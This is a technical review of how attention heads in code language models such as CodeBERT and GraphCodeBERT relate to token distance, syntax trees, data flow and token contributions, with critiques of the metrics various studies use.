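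Their larger measurements concern the last layer, where they used an algorithm to find the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that joins all the tokens without forming a loop. They excluded links from a token to itself and calculated two distances for each remaining link. The sequence distance is how far apart the tokens are in the text. The tree distance is the number of nodes between them in the concrete syntax tree, which keeps every token. In a short Python function, `def` and `return` can be many tokens apart in the text but have only three nodes between them in the tree.

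Zhang and colleagues could find links between tokens that were close in the syntax tree, however far apart they were in the sequence. This is evidence that CodeBERT's last layer doesn't attend only to neighbouring text. It is weaker evidence of how strong the distant links are, because the spanning tree has to connect every token and will keep a weak link if there is no better one. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare their links with randomly chosen pairs of tokens, which would show how often tokens far apart in the sequence are close in the syntax tree by chance.

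In 1,000 Python functions, the original CodeBERT produced 9 links between `def` and `return`. After Zhang and colleagues trained it further to write English descriptions of Python functions, it produced 122. They attribute the increase to training on a specific language. But the task changed too, and connecting a function's opening to what it returns could help the model describe the function. Training CodeBERT on Python without the description task would show whether the language alone explains the increase.

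Only a few heads supplied these links. The 122 links between `def` and `return` came mostly from heads 10 and 12 of the last layer. Another 1,826 links connected different occurrences of `self`, the name Python methods conventionally use for the object they belong to. These came more often from heads 1, 6 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the links were useful by giving them to a separate model. This model has to find variable-misuse bugs, where a programmer has used the wrong variable, and pick the right replacement.

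| Links given to the bug-finding model | Found and repaired the bug | Correctly judged whether there was a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring tokens only | 72.1% | 92.0% |
| Neighbours and CodeBERT links | 77.3% | 89.0% |
| Neighbours and GraphCodeBERT links | 77.8% | 90.4% |
| Links designed by hand | 78.2% | 90.4% |

Adding CodeBERT's links improved repair by 5 percentage points and came close to the hand-designed links, which took specialists much more work. The neighbours-only version was still the best at judging whether a function contained a bug. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version with the same number of random distant links, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from CodeBERT's links in particular.

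### Averages and maxima over heads

The average and the maximum over heads can give opposite impressions of the same layer. Suppose a layer has two heads, and the table shows the attention that `return` gives to three tokens. The token `def` is 40 positions before `return`.

| | Previous token | `return` itself | `def` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
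| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

When the weights are averaged across heads, the previous token receives the most attention, and 65% goes to the previous token and `return` itself. Taking the maximum across heads instead makes `def` the strongest link. Adding ten more heads identical to A would lower the average weight on `def` to 0.06 but leave the maximum at 0.7.

The maxima in the table add up to 1.7, so they are not shares of attention. In a layer of 12 heads they could add up to as much as 12. A grid of maxima with many bright points far from the diagonal doesn't show that most of the layer's attention is long-range, because a single head is enough to produce each point.

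A grid with bright points only along the diagonal is more informative, because no head in it gives a large weight to any distant token. In this respect, Zhang and colleagues' result for the lower layers is stronger than their result for the deeper ones, though it comes from the same few examples. Such a grid can still hide attention that is spread thinly. A head that divides its attention evenly among 200 tokens gives each only 0.005, which is nearly invisible on the grid, although about 99% of its attention goes beyond the immediate neighbours. Clark and colleagues found heads with similarly broad attention in the lower layers of English BERT, typically with at most 10% of their attention on any one word.

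The Java and CodeBERT results are compatible because the share of attention on immediate neighbours can stay at 30% in every layer while the rest moves from tokens a few places away to tokens much further off. Testing this on one model would require the full distribution of distances for every head and layer, which neither study gives.

Newer models also mix local and long-range heads within a layer. Ghaddar and colleagues restricted half the heads of Qwen3-8B, a generative model, to the most recent 1,024 tokens and tested whether it could find facts planted in long texts. The unrestricted model scored 99%. The restricted model scored 90% when they searched for the best heads to restrict, but at most 19% when they restricted whole layers chosen by simple rules.

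### Distance in English text

The pattern that Zhang and colleagues saw in CodeBERT also appears in some English models. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied GPT-2 small, a generative model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head they calculated the average distance between the token that gives attention and the token that receives it, weighted by the attention:

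$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}}$$

with the sums taken over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They left out the attention sink at the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention. Their distances therefore describe less than half of the model's attention.

Average attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but it was also greater in the first two layers than in the next three. Vig and Belinkov suggest that this is because many heads in the first two layers spread their attention widely. A head can have a high average distance either because it spreads its attention widely or because it focuses on distant tokens.

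The head with the highest average distance, 14.2 tokens, was of the second kind. It is in the middle of the network and attends to individual words in repeated phrases. That distance is unusually far, because attention spread evenly over a sentence of average length (27.7 tokens) would have an average distance of between 6 and 7 tokens. Heads within the same layer also differed greatly. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) describes a similar exception in a text model, using the similarity of the vectors that heads produce instead of attention weights. In layer 11, every head had an average distance below 50 tokens except one, which linked identical tokens across the whole text.

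Vig and Belinkov's results also show how easily distance can be mistaken for grammar. The GPT-2 head whose attention most often follows grammatical links between words attends to the previous token, almost regardless of what the words are. It scores well because 42% of adjacent words are grammatically linked. The same problem arises in code, where neighbouring tokens are usually close in the syntax tree, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at sequence distance.

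### The effects of code, architecture and training

Local attention also occurs in models trained on natural language. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that most heads in a small English–German translation model focus on words near the current position, and that both heads in the first encoder layer stay within one or two tokens of it. Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, trained the same small architecture separately on Python files and on two collections of English text. After averaging attention over heads and layers, Xiang treats an exponential fall with distance as the main trend in all three models and subtracts it before looking for other effects.

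Sharma and Fard conclude that this kind of behaviour depends mainly on the architecture, because their Java model is similar to English BERT. But the two models also share their training tasks. The nearest tokens are often the best clue to a hidden one in both Java and English, so training could produce local heads in both models even if the architecture didn't make them more likely.

Architecture alone does not determine how attention distance changes with depth. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 24-layer generative model with 1.6 billion parameters. One learned only from ordinary training data. The other first learned to predict grids of cells that change according to simple rules, then had the same training. The first model attended far back in its early layers and locally from about layer 15 onwards, while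 the second attended locally in its early layers and further back in its deeper ones.

The first model's pattern is roughly the reverse of GPT-2's, so deeper layers don't always attend further. The distances may not be directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues don't mention excluding the first token, and an attention sink there would inflate the distances. But they measured both of their models the same way, and the two still differ.

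An experiment on code-like text shows that a very small amount of training can change how far heads attend. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short programs made of assignments such as `K = apple`, `B = K` and `D = B`, and asked for the value of the last variable. Each program mixed several such chains. They measured how much more attention a line gave to earlier lines of its own chain than to the corresponding lines of another chain. This difference excludes most attention that depends only on position.

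In the original model, only attention to the line that defines the variable stood out consistently. Jin and colleagues then trained a small addition at layer 14, with 65,537 parameters (less than 0.01% of the model), and left the original weights unchanged. With this addition, attention reached two lines up the chain in layers 16 to 18, and three, four, six and seven lines up in layers 19 to 22. Accuracy on chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5% to 99%. The existing heads could therefore attend much further than they normally did, but they needed different information in the vectors to do so.

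Code may differ from English mainly in how far apart related tokens are. In Vig and Belinkov's English sentences, grammatically linked words are 3.89 tokens apart on average, and 99.8% of the links span 18 tokens or fewer. In Python, the whole body of a function can separate its `def` from its final `return`, and many lines can separate an `if` from its `else`. Zhang and colleagues argue that such distant pairs are much rarer in English, especially within a simple sentence. The contrast is smaller across sentences, because a pronoun or a repeated name can refer to something much earlier. One head in English BERT picked out a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest one.

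No study here measures attention distance in one architecture trained the same way on code and on English, with every head reported separately and the first token excluded. The study of the Java model comes closest, but its distance measurements cover only the token itself and its two neighbours. The Java model attends much less to special tokens than the English model does. Its heads are also slightly more alike, but one training run per language can't show whether that difference would recur.

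## Whether attention follows syntax and data flow

In one deep head of CodeBERT, two thirds of the strong attention weights join tokens that share a parent in the syntax tree. But neighbouring tokens are usually close in the tree, so a head can match the tree fairly well by attending only to nearby text. None of the main studies of syntax in code models measures how much of the match comes from this. The evidence on data flow is somewhat better, because researchers have switched off heads that link variables to their definitions and found that the model got worse at choosing variables.

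### Strong weights between tokens with the same parent

Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, analysed CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on 5,000 randomly chosen snippets from CodeSearchNet. They treat two tokens as related if they have the same parent in the syntax tree. In `return a + b;`, `a`, `+` and `b` are related because they share the addition node as their parent. `return` is not related to `a` because its parent is the node one level above the addition.

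For each head, Wan and colleagues take all the weights above 0.3 and calculate the proportion that join related tokens:

$$p_\alpha(f)=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c)>0.3]\cdot f(i,j)}{\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(c)>0.3]}$$

Here $C$ is the set of snippets, and $f(i,j)$ is 1 if tokens $i$ and $j$ are related and 0 otherwise. If a head has 200 weights above 0.3 and 130 of them join related tokens, it scores 65%. Wan and colleagues took the threshold from an earlier analysis of protein models. They ignored attention to [CLS] and [SEP], and left out heads with fewer than 100 weights above the threshold.

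The highest scores were 67.25% in CodeBERT (layer 11, head 1) and 59% in GraphCodeBERT (layer 12, head 9). Wan and colleagues conclude that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in deeper layers, and suggest that this is because deeper heads are better at attending to distant tokens.

These are the best of 144 heads in each model, and a head needs only one strong weight per 50 snippets to qualify, so a high score may describe a very small part of what a head does. Wan and colleagues also don't report what proportion of all token pairs are related, which Vig and Belinkov plotted as a baseline in their study of English. Without that baseline, 67.25% is hard to judge, because it would be impressive if 5% of pairs were related but not if 60% were.

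### Heads that respond to position and heads that respond to content

Wan and colleagues knew that some heads attend to a fixed position whatever the tokens are. To identify them, they borrowed a measure of variability from Vig and Belinkov:

$$\text{Variability}=\frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}|\alpha_{ij}(c)-\bar\alpha_{ij}|}{2\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(c)}$$

where $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all snippets. The score is 0 if the head distributes its attention identically in every snippet, and it approaches 1 as the pattern changes more. Suppose the tenth token gives all its attention to the third token in one snippet and to the sixth in another. Both averages are 0.5, and the variability is also 0.5.

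Three CodeBERT heads illustrate the range. Layer 2, head 3 mostly attends to the next token. Layer 5, head 11 spreads its attention almost evenly and has a variability of 0.25. Layer 11, head 1, which has the highest syntax score, depends on content. (The paper's text mixes up the first two heads, but its figure caption labels them clearly.)

The measure covers only the first ten tokens of each snippet. Nearly every Python function starts with `def`, a name and a bracket, so a head that responds to content could appear to respond to position. The printed formula also leaves out attention to later tokens. That works for Vig and Belinkov's GPT-2, which cannot attend to later tokens, but in CodeBERT it would miss a head's attention to the next token.

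### The case against the 0.3 threshold

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) object in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of attention weights. They also found that the highest-scoring heads often attend only to the next token, as head 1 in layer 9 of CodeBERT does. The score measures precision, the proportion of strong links that join related tokens. Recall, the proportion of related pairs that have a strong link, was much lower, at no more than about a quarter.

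The 99.5% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the weights from one token sum to 1 and at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a 200-token function, at least 98.5% of the weights fall below that threshold even if every head is sharply focused. Anand and colleagues prefer a threshold of 0.05, which also discards about 98% of CodeBERT's weights, according to the appendix of *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*.

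A better form of the objection is that Wan and colleagues' score ignores most of the attention in a 200-token function. The appendix reports that 0.14% of CodeBERT's weights exceed 0.3, the score's cutoff. At that length, an average head has 0.28 such weights per token. Each is between 0.3 and 1, so together they hold between 8% and 28% of the attention.

### How closeness alone can look like syntax

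If ten lines of code each consist of the call `f(a, b, c)`, each line has eight tokens. The brackets, commas and arguments share a parent, which gives 42 (7 × 6) related pairs per line, counting both directions. The name `f` has a different parent and is related to none of them. Over the ten lines, 420 of the 6,320 possible pairs are related, or 6.6%.

A head that always attends to the next token, regardless of syntax, would make 79 links, 60 of which would join related tokens. The other 19 would either start at `f` or run from the end of one line to the start of the next.

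| Head | Links | Links between related tokens | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attends to the next token | 79 | 60 | 76% | 14% |
| Always attends two tokens ahead, with adjacent pairs excluded | 78 | 50 | 64% | 17% |
| Random links, all pairs | – | – | 6.6% | – |
| Random links, adjacent pairs excluded | – | – | 4.9% | – |

The next-token head has high precision and low recall, the combination that Anand and colleagues observed. Its precision would usually be lower in real code, which has fewer long argument lists. Adjacent tokens on the same line are not always related, although Anand and colleagues write that they are. In their own example, `if var1 == var2:`, `if` and `var1` are three steps apart in the tree, while tokens with the same parent are two steps apart.

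Wan and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. A footnote to their definition of related tokens excludes pairs that are adjacent in the text. Their formula doesn't show whether such pairs are also missing from the denominator, and the two possibilities have different consequences:

- If adjacent pairs count as unrelated, a next-token head scores 0%. The 67.25% would then mean that two thirds of the head's strong weights join related tokens that are not neighbours.
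- If adjacent pairs are left out completely, the score describes only the remaining strong weights. A head could give 95% of its strong weights to the next token and still score 67.25% on the other 5%.

In both cases, next-token attention can't have produced the 67.25% figure. Anand and colleagues count adjacent tokens as related, so their finding about next-token heads applies to their own version of the score but may not apply to the heads Wan and colleagues single out.

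Excluding adjacent pairs, as the footnote does, doesn't remove the effect of closeness. In the example, a head that always attends two tokens ahead still scores 64% with those pairs excluded, against 4.9% for random links. Layer 11, head 1 is unlikely to be this rigid, because the variability measure indicates that its attention depends on content. But the attention of a head that attends to the nearest comma or bracket also depends on content, and that head would score well for the same reason. The exclusion doesn't affect the objection about recall either.

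Natural-language researchers had already dealt with this problem by comparing each head with a rule based on position. Clark and colleagues used a baseline that picks the word at a fixed distance, with the best distance chosen for each grammatical relation. Some BERT heads beat it easily, but for many relations BERT was only slightly better. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, a head counts as syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than that of the most common relative position. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Anand and colleagues compare the heads they study with such a rule.

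Another experiment by Wan and colleagues controls for closeness much better. They measured how much each token's attention differs from its neighbour's, cut the code where the difference was largest, and repeated this within each piece until they had a complete tree. Because every comparison is between adjacent tokens, a head that always attends a fixed distance away produces the same difference everywhere and gives no basis for choosing where to cut.

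| Method | Match with the real Python syntax tree (F1) |
|---|---|
| Random cuts | 16.93 |
| CodeBERT's vectors before the first layer | 19.13 |
| Always splitting off the first token | 26.36 |
| CodeBERT, layer 8, average of all heads | 45.37 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 8, head 10 | 51.34 |

The lead of 19 points over the best simple rule is the best evidence in the study that attention reflects syntax and not just closeness. Wan and colleagues report the best combination of layer, head and distance measure, which makes the results for the two models look somewhat better than if they had chosen one combination in advance, but that is unlikely to explain so large a lead.

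### How many relations a head captures

Anand and colleagues chose an attention threshold of 0.05 because it gave most heads their best balance of precision and recall. They then tested models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python functions and selected the head in each layer with the best balance. These heads captured 30–40% of syntactic relations and about 50% of data-flow relations.

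The lower threshold improves recall but reduces precision. In the middle layers that Anand and colleagues plot, the best F-scores are around 0.3. At a recall of 35%, an F-score of 0.3 implies a precision of about 26%, so roughly three quarters of the links in such a head would join unrelated tokens.

Anand and colleagues conclude that attention misses most relations in code, but each of their figures is for a single head, and other heads in the same layer may capture different relations. Two heads that each capture a different 35% would together capture 70%. A model also doesn't need a direct link between every related pair. The seven related tokens in `(a, b, c)` form 42 pairs, but six links are enough to connect them, because information can pass through intermediate tokens from one layer to the next.

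The same considerations affect Anand and colleagues' results for large models. In the deeper layers of CodeGen, a generative model with 3.7 billion parameters, even the best heads captured almost no relations. CodeGen's tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so if the researchers count each pair in both directions, recall can't exceed 50%. An attention sink could lower recall much further, because if the first token receives 80% of a token's attention, at most three other weights can exceed the 0.05 threshold. The researchers don't mention excluding the first token, so CodeGen's deep layers may contain syntactic links that are too weak to pass the threshold.

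They suggest that large models perform well on benchmarks by memorising code, since these models outperform small ones while capturing fewer relations. Alternatively, how closely single heads match the syntax tree may be a poor guide to a model's ability.

### Links between syntax tokens and identifiers

Anand and colleagues also report that models link keywords and punctuation to one another, and identifiers to one another, but rarely link the two groups. In `if ignore is None`, for example, the best-balanced head in layer 9 of CodeBERT links `if` to `is` but not to the variable `ignore`. They argue that this limits a model's ability to follow a program, because the path the program takes depends on the value of the condition.

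Their main evidence is the number of links they would have to add or delete to turn a head's links into the syntax relations. They calculated this number for relations among syntax tokens only, and again for all tokens. Including identifiers raised it by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so they infer that the additional links are missing.

The inference is too strong. Suppose that including identifiers adds 100 relations and the head already has links for 40 of them. Matching the head to the syntax then takes 40 fewer deletions and 60 more additions, so the cost rises by 20. A higher cost means that the head lacks more than half of the added links, but even the best heads lack most syntactic links. To show that links to identifiers are especially rare, Anand and colleagues would need to report recall separately for each kind of pair.

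Their tests of the model's internal vectors also make it unlikely that the connection is entirely missing. Given the vectors of a keyword and an identifier from layer 9 of CodeBERT, their method predicted whether the two tokens had the same parent with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may again come from closeness, because tokens with the same parent are usually nearer to each other. But the vectors contain more information about these pairs than the strongest links in any one head would suggest.

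### The CAT-score and its fall with depth

The ranking of token types by Chen and colleagues was the first step towards their CAT-score, which measures how well attention matches distance in the syntax tree. They keep only the token types that rank highest, then mark the quarter of token pairs with the most attention and the quarter that are closest in the tree. The score is the number of pairs with both marks divided by the number with at least one:

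$$\text{CAT}=\frac{\#\{A_{ij}>\theta_A\ \text{and}\ D_{ij}<\theta_D\}}{\#\{A_{ij}>\theta_A\ \text{or}\ D_{ij}<\theta_D\}}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight averaged over a layer's heads, $D_{ij}$ is the distance in the tree, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_D$ are the thresholds. If attention were independent of the tree, about 6% of pairs would have both marks and 44% would have at least one, so the score would be about 0.14, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

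The CAT-score generally falls with depth in every model and language, changing most sharply in layers 4 to 8. This seems to contradict Wan and colleagues, who found the best-aligned heads in the last two layers, but the score could fall simply because attention becomes less local. Chen and colleagues add a link to the tree between every pair of adjacent tokens, and call these links data-flow edges whether or not a value passes between the tokens. Tokens three places apart in the text are then at most three steps apart in the tree. Attention to nearby text therefore raises the CAT-score directly. Zhang, Li and Jin's attention grids suggest that attention does become less local with depth in CodeBERT.

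Chen and colleagues support the score by showing that it ranks GraphCodeBERT above CodeBERT and CodeBERT above RoBERTa, the same order as the models' performance at describing code in English. Three models is a small sample, however, and UniXcoder doesn't fit the pattern. CodeBERT also did better than GraphCodeBERT in experiments by Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues.

### Data flow

Closeness is less of a problem for data flow, because a variable may get its value many lines before the program uses it, but repeated names are a problem. In `x = 1; y = x; x = 2; return x`, the returned value comes from `x = 2`. A head that attends to every earlier `x` will include the right one without following the flow of values. With a threshold of 0.05, a token can have up to 19 links, so such a head would often count as capturing the relation. This could explain some of the 50% recall that Anand and colleagues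 report.

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared code models with larger language models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama. It counted the heads that give significantly more attention to tokens from related statements than to other tokens. In CodeBERT, 133 of 144 heads favoured data-dependent tokens in Java, and 115 did so in a collection of C and C++ programs. For control flow, which links each statement to those that can run immediately after it, the counts were 129 in Java and 141 in C and C++.

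The control-flow result shows why these counts are hard to interpret. The statement that runs next is usually the next one in the text, so most local heads will favour it. When Ma and colleagues tried to recover their three kinds of relation from the models' vectors, control flow gave the worst results. It should have been easier to recover if so many heads were tracking it. They also used more than 10,000 inputs for the smaller models, enough that a tiny difference in attention can be statistically significant.

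The counts for larger models are less stable. In CodeLlama, 100 heads favoured data-dependent tokens in Java and 977 in C and C++. But the paper lists only 960 heads for the model, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. No head in StarCoder, CodeLlama or the decoder of CodeT5+ favoured control-dependent tokens, such as the statements inside an `if`. Ma and colleagues suggest that decoders concentrate on recent tokens because their task is to predict the next one.

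Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, measured how much each head attends from a variable's use to its definitions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this attention was concentrated in a few heads. To test whether these data-flow heads matter, they hid a variable in real code, had the model restore it, and compared the effect of removing the eight strongest heads with that of removing eight random ones.

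| Model and language | All heads | Without the 8 data-flow heads | Without 8 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

Removing the data-flow heads lowered scores more than removing random heads did in all four cases. The result is least clear for Llama in Python, where removing random heads caused more than half as large a drop. Qwen still scored 0.853 in Python without its eight strongest data-flow heads, so it must have other ways to choose most variables. Its high scores are also evidence against Anand and colleagues' suggestion that a failure to follow program flow could be a fundamental limitation of transformers.

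A smaller experiment shows that such heads can do more than match names. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer to follow chains of up to four assignments among irrelevant chains. The model guessed at first, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned a general method. Interventions in the trained model showed that specialised heads carry information between positions.

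### Why the studies disagree about layers

In 12-layer models, the studies place syntax anywhere from layer 2 to layer 12. They measure different things and treat adjacent tokens differently.

| Measurement | What it uses | Adjacent tokens | Where syntax is clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, strong weights | best head in each layer | excluded | layers 11–12 |
| Wan and colleagues, tree building | average of heads or best head | the only pairs compared | layers 8–9 |
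| Wan and colleagues, distances between vectors | vectors | included | layer 5 |
| Anand and colleagues, recall | best-balanced head in each layer | counted as related | before the deepest layers in encoder models |
| Chen and colleagues, CAT-score | average of heads | always one step apart | early layers |
| Ma and colleagues, related pairs | vectors | included | layers 2–4 |

Anand and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wan and colleagues to the threshold and the choice of heads, but the treatment of adjacent tokens is at least as likely a cause. If early layers attend mostly to neighbours, counting neighbours as related will favour early layers, and excluding them will favour deep ones. Anand and colleagues changed all three at once, so their results can't separate the effects. The treatment of adjacent tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the decline in deep layers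 appeared in encoder models but not in encoder-decoder models.

A vector in layer 5 can contain syntax that earlier heads added, even if no head in layer 5 follows the syntax tree, so results from vectors don't directly show where heads look. Wan and colleagues trained a simple mapping to predict distances in the tree from CodeBERT's vectors. The correlation with the true distances was 0.85 in layer 5, but it was already 0.60 before the first layer, before any head had moved information.

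The best layer for recovering syntax also depends on which aspect of syntax researchers look for. Ma and colleagues could best tell whether two pieces of code belong to the same part of the syntax tree by using layers 2 to 4 of the smaller models and layers 4 and 5 of the larger ones. The role of a single token, such as whether a bracket belongs to a condition or to a list of arguments, was generally easier to recover from deeper layers. They suggest that vectors in deeper layers may still contain the relations between tokens, but that other information makes those relations harder to detect.

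## Whether a high attention weight means a large contribution

A high attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution, because a head multiplies the weight by a vector that may be very short. In CodeBERT, special tokens have the highest average weights but contribute less than identifiers do. Similarly, CodeBERT learns code search almost as well without punctuation and operators in its input, even though they make up about half of a typical Java function.

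### Attention weight times transformed input

A head multiplies its weighted average of value vectors by an output matrix, $W^O$, before passing it on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that multiplying each value vector by $W^O$ first gives the same result. This splits the head's output for token $i$ into one part for each token it attends to:

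$$y_i=\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_jW^V+b^V)\Big)W^O=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector as it enters the layer, and $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the learned matrix and offset that turn it into a value vector. Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, and the length of that contribution is the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times the length of $f(x_j)$.

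In the earlier example, `b` in `return a + b;` gave 40% of its attention to `+`. Adding invented vector lengths shows how little that weight may move:

| | `return` | `a` | `+` | `b` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Length of $f(x)$ | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Length of contribution | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The operator receives twice as much attention as `a`, but its contribution is only an eighth as long.

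A very short contribution has little effect on the output, but a long one isn't necessarily informative. Length ignores direction, so the contributions of `return` and `b` could both be long and still cancel out if they point in opposite directions. The offset $b^V$ also changes the length of every $f(x)$ without distinguishing between tokens. Because the weights sum to 1, it adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends.

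### Special tokens in BERT and CodeBERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the length of $f(x)$ in English BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be short where its weight was high. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. A higher weight therefore usually means a larger contribution for ordinary words, and the mismatch between the two occurs mainly with special tokens and punctuation.

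This explains why Clark and colleagues found that changing the attention to [SEP] would hardly affect BERT's predictions. It also supports their suggestion that heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing useful to collect.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method against human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English word. They trained German–English translation models and used attention to guess the matches. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they picked the word with the largest attention weight and 25.0% when they picked the one with the longest contribution vector. Vector length therefore adds information, though the improvement was modest.

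In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Tushar Sharma (not the Rishab Sharma of the Java BERT study) applied the method to CodeBERT, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions. CodeBERT's versions of [CLS] and [SEP] had higher average weights than any type of code token. [CLS] had the highest average weight in layers 2 to 4, then attention shifted towards [SEP], which peaked between layers 5 and 7. When Saad and Sharma multiplied the weights by vector length, both special tokens fell below identifiers and punctuation.

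Accounting for vector length mostly corrects the estimated contribution of special tokens. The order of the ordinary code categories stayed about the same, so the correction gives no reason to reject the earlier rankings of identifiers, keywords and operators.

### Why two studies disagree about special tokens

Sharma and Fard had reported that special tokens receive little attention in their Java model. The two studies differ in many ways, and researchers have tested only a few of them:

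| Possible explanation | Java BERT | CodeBERT study | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | Java | Java and Python | Similar results in both languages |
| Splitting of names into subtokens | recombined | averaged | Similar results for unsplit code in the Java model; not tested in CodeBERT |
| Training data | 164,923 functions without comments | a larger collection in six languages, with descriptions | Not tested |
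| Training tasks | predicting hidden tokens; judging whether one stretch follows another | predicting hidden tokens; spotting replaced tokens | Not tested |
| Normalisation | per occurrence for special tokens, total share for identifiers | average for every category | Not tested |

Normalisation alone could explain much of the conflict. If 30 identifiers share the 30–45% of attention reported for the Java model, each receives 1–1.5% on average. A [SEP] token with 5% would then rank far below identifiers as a group but well above a typical identifier. Saad and Sharma also average the attention to the parts of a split name, which lowers the scores of long identifiers but not those of special tokens.

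This can't explain why special tokens receive so much less attention in the Java model than in English BERT. A plausible reason is that the Java model was trained on relatively little code and may not have learned to use special tokens as attention sinks. The tasks could matter too. Neither group ran both measurements on both models, which would show how much of the conflict is real.

CodeBERT and the Java model probably differ less in how much special tokens contribute than in how much attention weight those tokens receive. Special tokens contribute little in CodeBERT despite their high weights, and they probably contribute little in the Java model because their weights are low. Confirming this for the Java model would require measuring its vectors.

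### Agreement with the syntax tree

Saad and Sharma also repeated the test by Wan and colleagues, which counts how many strong links join tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. They compared links chosen by attention weight with links chosen by the length of the contribution. These are the best heads in six of CodeBERT's layers, for Python:

| Layer | Attention weight | Length of contribution |
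|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

Saad and Sharma conclude that contributions generally reflect syntax better than weights do. The gains in layers 2, 4 and 5 are large, but part of them may come from special tokens. These have no parent in the syntax tree, so every strong link to one lowers the score. Wan and colleagues left such links out, but Saad and Sharma don't mention doing so.

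Suppose a head has 1,000 weights above the threshold, of which 548 link related tokens and 343 go to special tokens. The head scores 54.8%. Without the special tokens it would score 548 out of 657, or 83.4%, even though its attention to the code is unchanged. If the special tokens have short vectors, multiplying each weight by the vector's length would drop many of their links below the threshold.

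The 0.3 threshold also means different things for the two measures. An attention weight above 0.3 is more than 30% of a token's attention, but Saad and Sharma rescaled the contributions to run from 0 to 1 before applying the same cutoff. If one contribution is exceptionally large, few others will pass, and the score will describe only the strongest links. It would be fairer to compare the same number of links from each measure, with special tokens excluded.

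Even then, closeness in the text could account for much of the agreement in layer 2, because CodeBERT's lower layers attend mostly to nearby tokens.

### Removing tokens that receive little attention

If attention shows which tokens matter, removing the tokens that receive the least attention should do little harm. *Diet Code Is Healthy* tested this with DietCode. This method looks up the average attention of each distinct token and each kind of statement, keeps the highest-scoring statements that roughly fit a length limit, and then deletes the lowest-scoring tokens until the code fits.

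The researchers cut the maximum input from 200 tokens to 120 for code search and from 256 to 150 for describing code. This reduced computation by about 40%. They then trained CodeBERT on the shortened code and compared DietCode with two simpler methods, removing random tokens and keeping only the most common ones:

| Input | Java search | Python search | Java descriptions | Python descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
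| Full | 0.74 | 0.84 | 18.95 | 19.04 |
| Shortened by attention | 0.71 | 0.81 | 17.29 | 17.08 |
| Shortened at random | 0.68 | 0.80 | 15.63 | 16.04 |
| Most common tokens kept | 0.66 | 0.78 | 16.13 | 16.55 |

The search scores are mean reciprocal ranks (MRR). A search scores 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The description scores are BLEU scores.

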